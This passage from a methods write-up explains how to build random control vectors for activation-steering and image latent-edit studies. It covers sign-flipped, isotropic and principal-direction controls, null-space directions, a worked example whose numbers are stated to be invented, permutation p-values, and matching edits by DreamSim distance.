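In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) built an even closer control. Their targeted direction, meant to make the language model Qwen3-14B less likely to agree with users' mistakes, is the average difference between paired activations. They made each control vector by randomly flipping the signs of these differences before averaging. They compared the targeted direction with 320 of these vectors, 320 isotropic ones and 320 drawn from the eight main directions in which the activations vary. The targeted direction's effect on the model's preference between answers was 4.23.

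| Control | 95th percentile of its effect | Draws that exceeded 4.23 | Standard deviation of its cosine with the targeted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.014 |
| Eight main directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.338 |
| Random signs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.577 |

The targeted direction passed the first two comparisons but narrowly failed the third, at the strict significance threshold of 0.01 that Luo and colleagues set in advance. The last column helps explain why. All four draws that exceeded the targeted effect had cosines above 0.80 with the targeted direction. They were nearly copies of it, so the failure doesn't show that an unrelated direction works equally well.

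This problem would be worse with DreamSim. A vector with a cosine of −0.9 would probably reverse the language model's change in behavior, but it could move an image about as far as a vector with a cosine of +0.9. A quarter of the random-sign draws had cosines above 0.5, and a similar share must have had cosines below −0.5. About half of such controls would therefore closely resemble the targeted edit or its reverse, and either kind would give large distances.

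### Inert directions

*Make it SING* (Yadid, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses directions that don't affect an image classifier's scores. The classifier's last layer multiplies a list of features f by a matrix W to get one score per class. If Wν = 0, then W(f + ν) = Wf, so adding ν leaves every score unchanged. Such vectors make up the null space of W. In ResNet50, which converts 2,048 features into 1,000 scores, the null space has at least 1,048 dimensions, so a random isotropic vector has about half its squared length there.

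The supplement to *Make it SING* compares a null vector, an isotropic vector and a principal vector, all with the same norm. The principal vector lies along a direction that strongly affects the scores. The null vector barely changed the scores, while the other two changed them noticeably. The researchers then converted one image's features into CLIP embeddings and generated pictures from them, using the same starting noise for all three versions. Across four seeds, the null vector preserved the general class of the object, and the other two vectors changed the pictures more. The score changes appear only in graphs and the pictures come from a single set of features, so the experiment doesn't give a ratio that other studies could use.

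Comparing all three is still a good design. The null vector shows how much change to expect from an edit that should do nothing, and the principal vector shows how much a strong edit of the same size can do. With only an isotropic control, readers can't tell whether a small random effect is close to zero or close to the largest possible effect.

However, a vector can leave one output unchanged and still change another. When Yadid and colleagues removed the null component from ResNet50's features, the class scores stayed the same but the CLIP embedding moved, sometimes in ways related to the object's class. A control for a latent edit therefore has to leave the finished image unchanged. In a GAN, the bottom eigenvectors that Wang and Ponce studied are good candidates, since about half of the responses in their study reported no visible change. If an edit along one of them gives a substantial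 DreamSim distance, something else, such as unmatched sampler noise, is probably adding to every distance in the study.

### A worked example

Suppose a search has found a direction that should make people look older when we add it to the embedding of "person". The numbers in this example are invented.

1. Write 40 prompts that contain "person", choose three seeds for each, and generate the 120 unedited images.
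2. Draw 20 isotropic vectors and 20 matched-spread vectors, each of the latter being the difference between the embeddings of two unrelated nouns. Rescale them all to the norm of the targeted edit.
3. Add each of the 41 vectors at four strengths, with the same prompts, seeds, tokens and sampling steps. This makes 19,680 edited images. Choose the strength for the main comparison before looking at the results.
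4. Measure the DreamSim distance between each edited image and the unedited image with the same prompt and seed. For a practical ceiling, also measure the distances between unedited images that share a prompt but have different seeds.
5. Average the distances within each prompt, subtract the control average from the targeted average, and compute a confidence interval from the 40 differences. Images from the same prompt are not independent, so treating all 120 as separate observations would make the interval too narrow.
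6. Score the quality of every image, and have a judge say whether the person looks older or younger than in the unedited version.

If we use the same 20 random vectors on every prompt, we can average each vector's effect across prompts and rank the targeted vector's average against theirs. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) also keeps its five random vectors fixed across all test items, and it reports how much the result depends on which vectors were drawn. In one condition, the average effect ranged only from 4.84 to 5.06 across the five vectors.

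| Strength | Targeted | Isotropic | Matched spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.40 |

Images from two different seeds are 0.45 apart on average, so at strength 10, the main strength, the targeted edit moves the image about half as far as a new seed would. At this strength, all three kinds of edit keep quality close to that of the unedited images. At strength 20, quality falls from 0.70 to 0.55 with the matched-spread vectors, but only to 0.66 with the targeted vector. Image damage therefore probably accounts for some of the 0.40 distance at strength 20, and we should not rely on that row.

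At strength 10, the targeted distance exceeds the isotropic one by 0.16 on average. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.06 across prompts, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.18. The average difference from the matched-spread vectors is 0.02. With a standard deviation of 0.09, the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.05, so the targeted distance is not clearly larger than the distance for this control.

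These intervals describe how the results vary across prompts, but not how unusual the direction is among random ones. For that, we count the control vectors whose average distance is at least as large as the targeted one. If b of B vectors qualify, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

If none of the 20 isotropic vectors and seven of the 20 matched-spread vectors qualify, the p-values are 1/21 (0.048) and 8/21 (0.38). The lowest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 draws and 0.09 with Henry's ten, so a stricter threshold requires more draws. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore treats comparisons with 20 draws as descriptive.

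We can conclude that the image responds more to this direction than to a typical direction in the embedding space, but not that the direction is unusually powerful, because ordinary differences between nouns change the image about as much. The two effects may not be equal, since the interval includes an advantage of up to 0.05 for the targeted edit. Reporting only the isotropic result, that the targeted edit had nearly four times the effect of a random one, would be accurate but would mislead most readers.

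The second metric can help determine whether the direction controls age. Suppose the judge finds the person older in 84 percent of the targeted images and younger in 3 percent, compared with 9 and 8 percent of the matched-spread images. The direction then has a specific effect on age, even though it changes the picture no more than many other vectors do. If the targeted figures were 12 and 9 percent instead, we would have little evidence that it controls age.

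It also helps to include a direction that should pass. Luo and colleagues used one that makes a model continue English text in French, and in Qwen3-14B it beat all three kinds of control they tried. In our example, we could use the difference between the embeddings for "old person" and "young person". If the judge didn't find that this direction made people look older more effectively than the matched-spread vectors did, we would suspect a problem with the test before blaming the direction we had found.

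### Matching the image distance instead of the norm

Wu and Summa compared two editing methods at strengths that preserved about the same amount of content. Luo and colleagues similarly adjusted the strength of every vector, including their random controls, until each changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount, before comparing their effects on the targeted behavior.

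For latent edits, we can adjust the strength of each vector until the image reaches a fixed DreamSim distance D from the original. For a small edit of strength λ along a unit direction v, the approximation from the GAN experiments gives

2D ≈ λ² vᵀHv

where H is now the matrix for DreamSim. Let s be a score for the intended attribute and ∇s its gradient with respect to the latent variable. The edit changes s by about λ v·∇s, and substituting for λ gives

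Δs ≈ √(2D) × (v·∇s) / √(vᵀHv)

With D fixed, directions differ only in the fraction, which measures how much of the intended change an edit achieves per unit of overall change in the image.

In the invented example, the targeted edit reaches a DreamSim distance of 0.22 at strength 10. A matched-spread vector would need a strength of about 11 to reach the same distance, and an isotropic one about 22. We would then compare how often the judge finds the person older at those strengths. We can't use DreamSim distance as the result because we have made it equal for every edit, but we can report the strength each kind of vector needed.

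This method can make a random control stronger, but it doesn't always. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, isotropic vectors had 26.5 percent of the targeted effect on average after matching. Raj tested directions for seven behaviors in four language models against norm-matched vectors, vectors built from shuffled labels and vectors matched on their unrelated effects. The average effect of all three controls stayed near zero, while the targeted directions raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points.

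The disadvantage of matching distances is that a weak direction may need a very long vector to reach the target. An isotropic edit at strength 22 might reach it mostly by damaging the picture, which would make it a poor test of how specific the targeted edit is. Quality scores should reveal the damage, and a smaller target distance may avoid it. Luo et al. and Raj also set their strengths on separate prompts, so that the test results couldn't influence the choice. For a local edit, such as a change to a dress, matching only the distance outside the edited region may be better, because it is closer to the unrelated effects that these studies matched.
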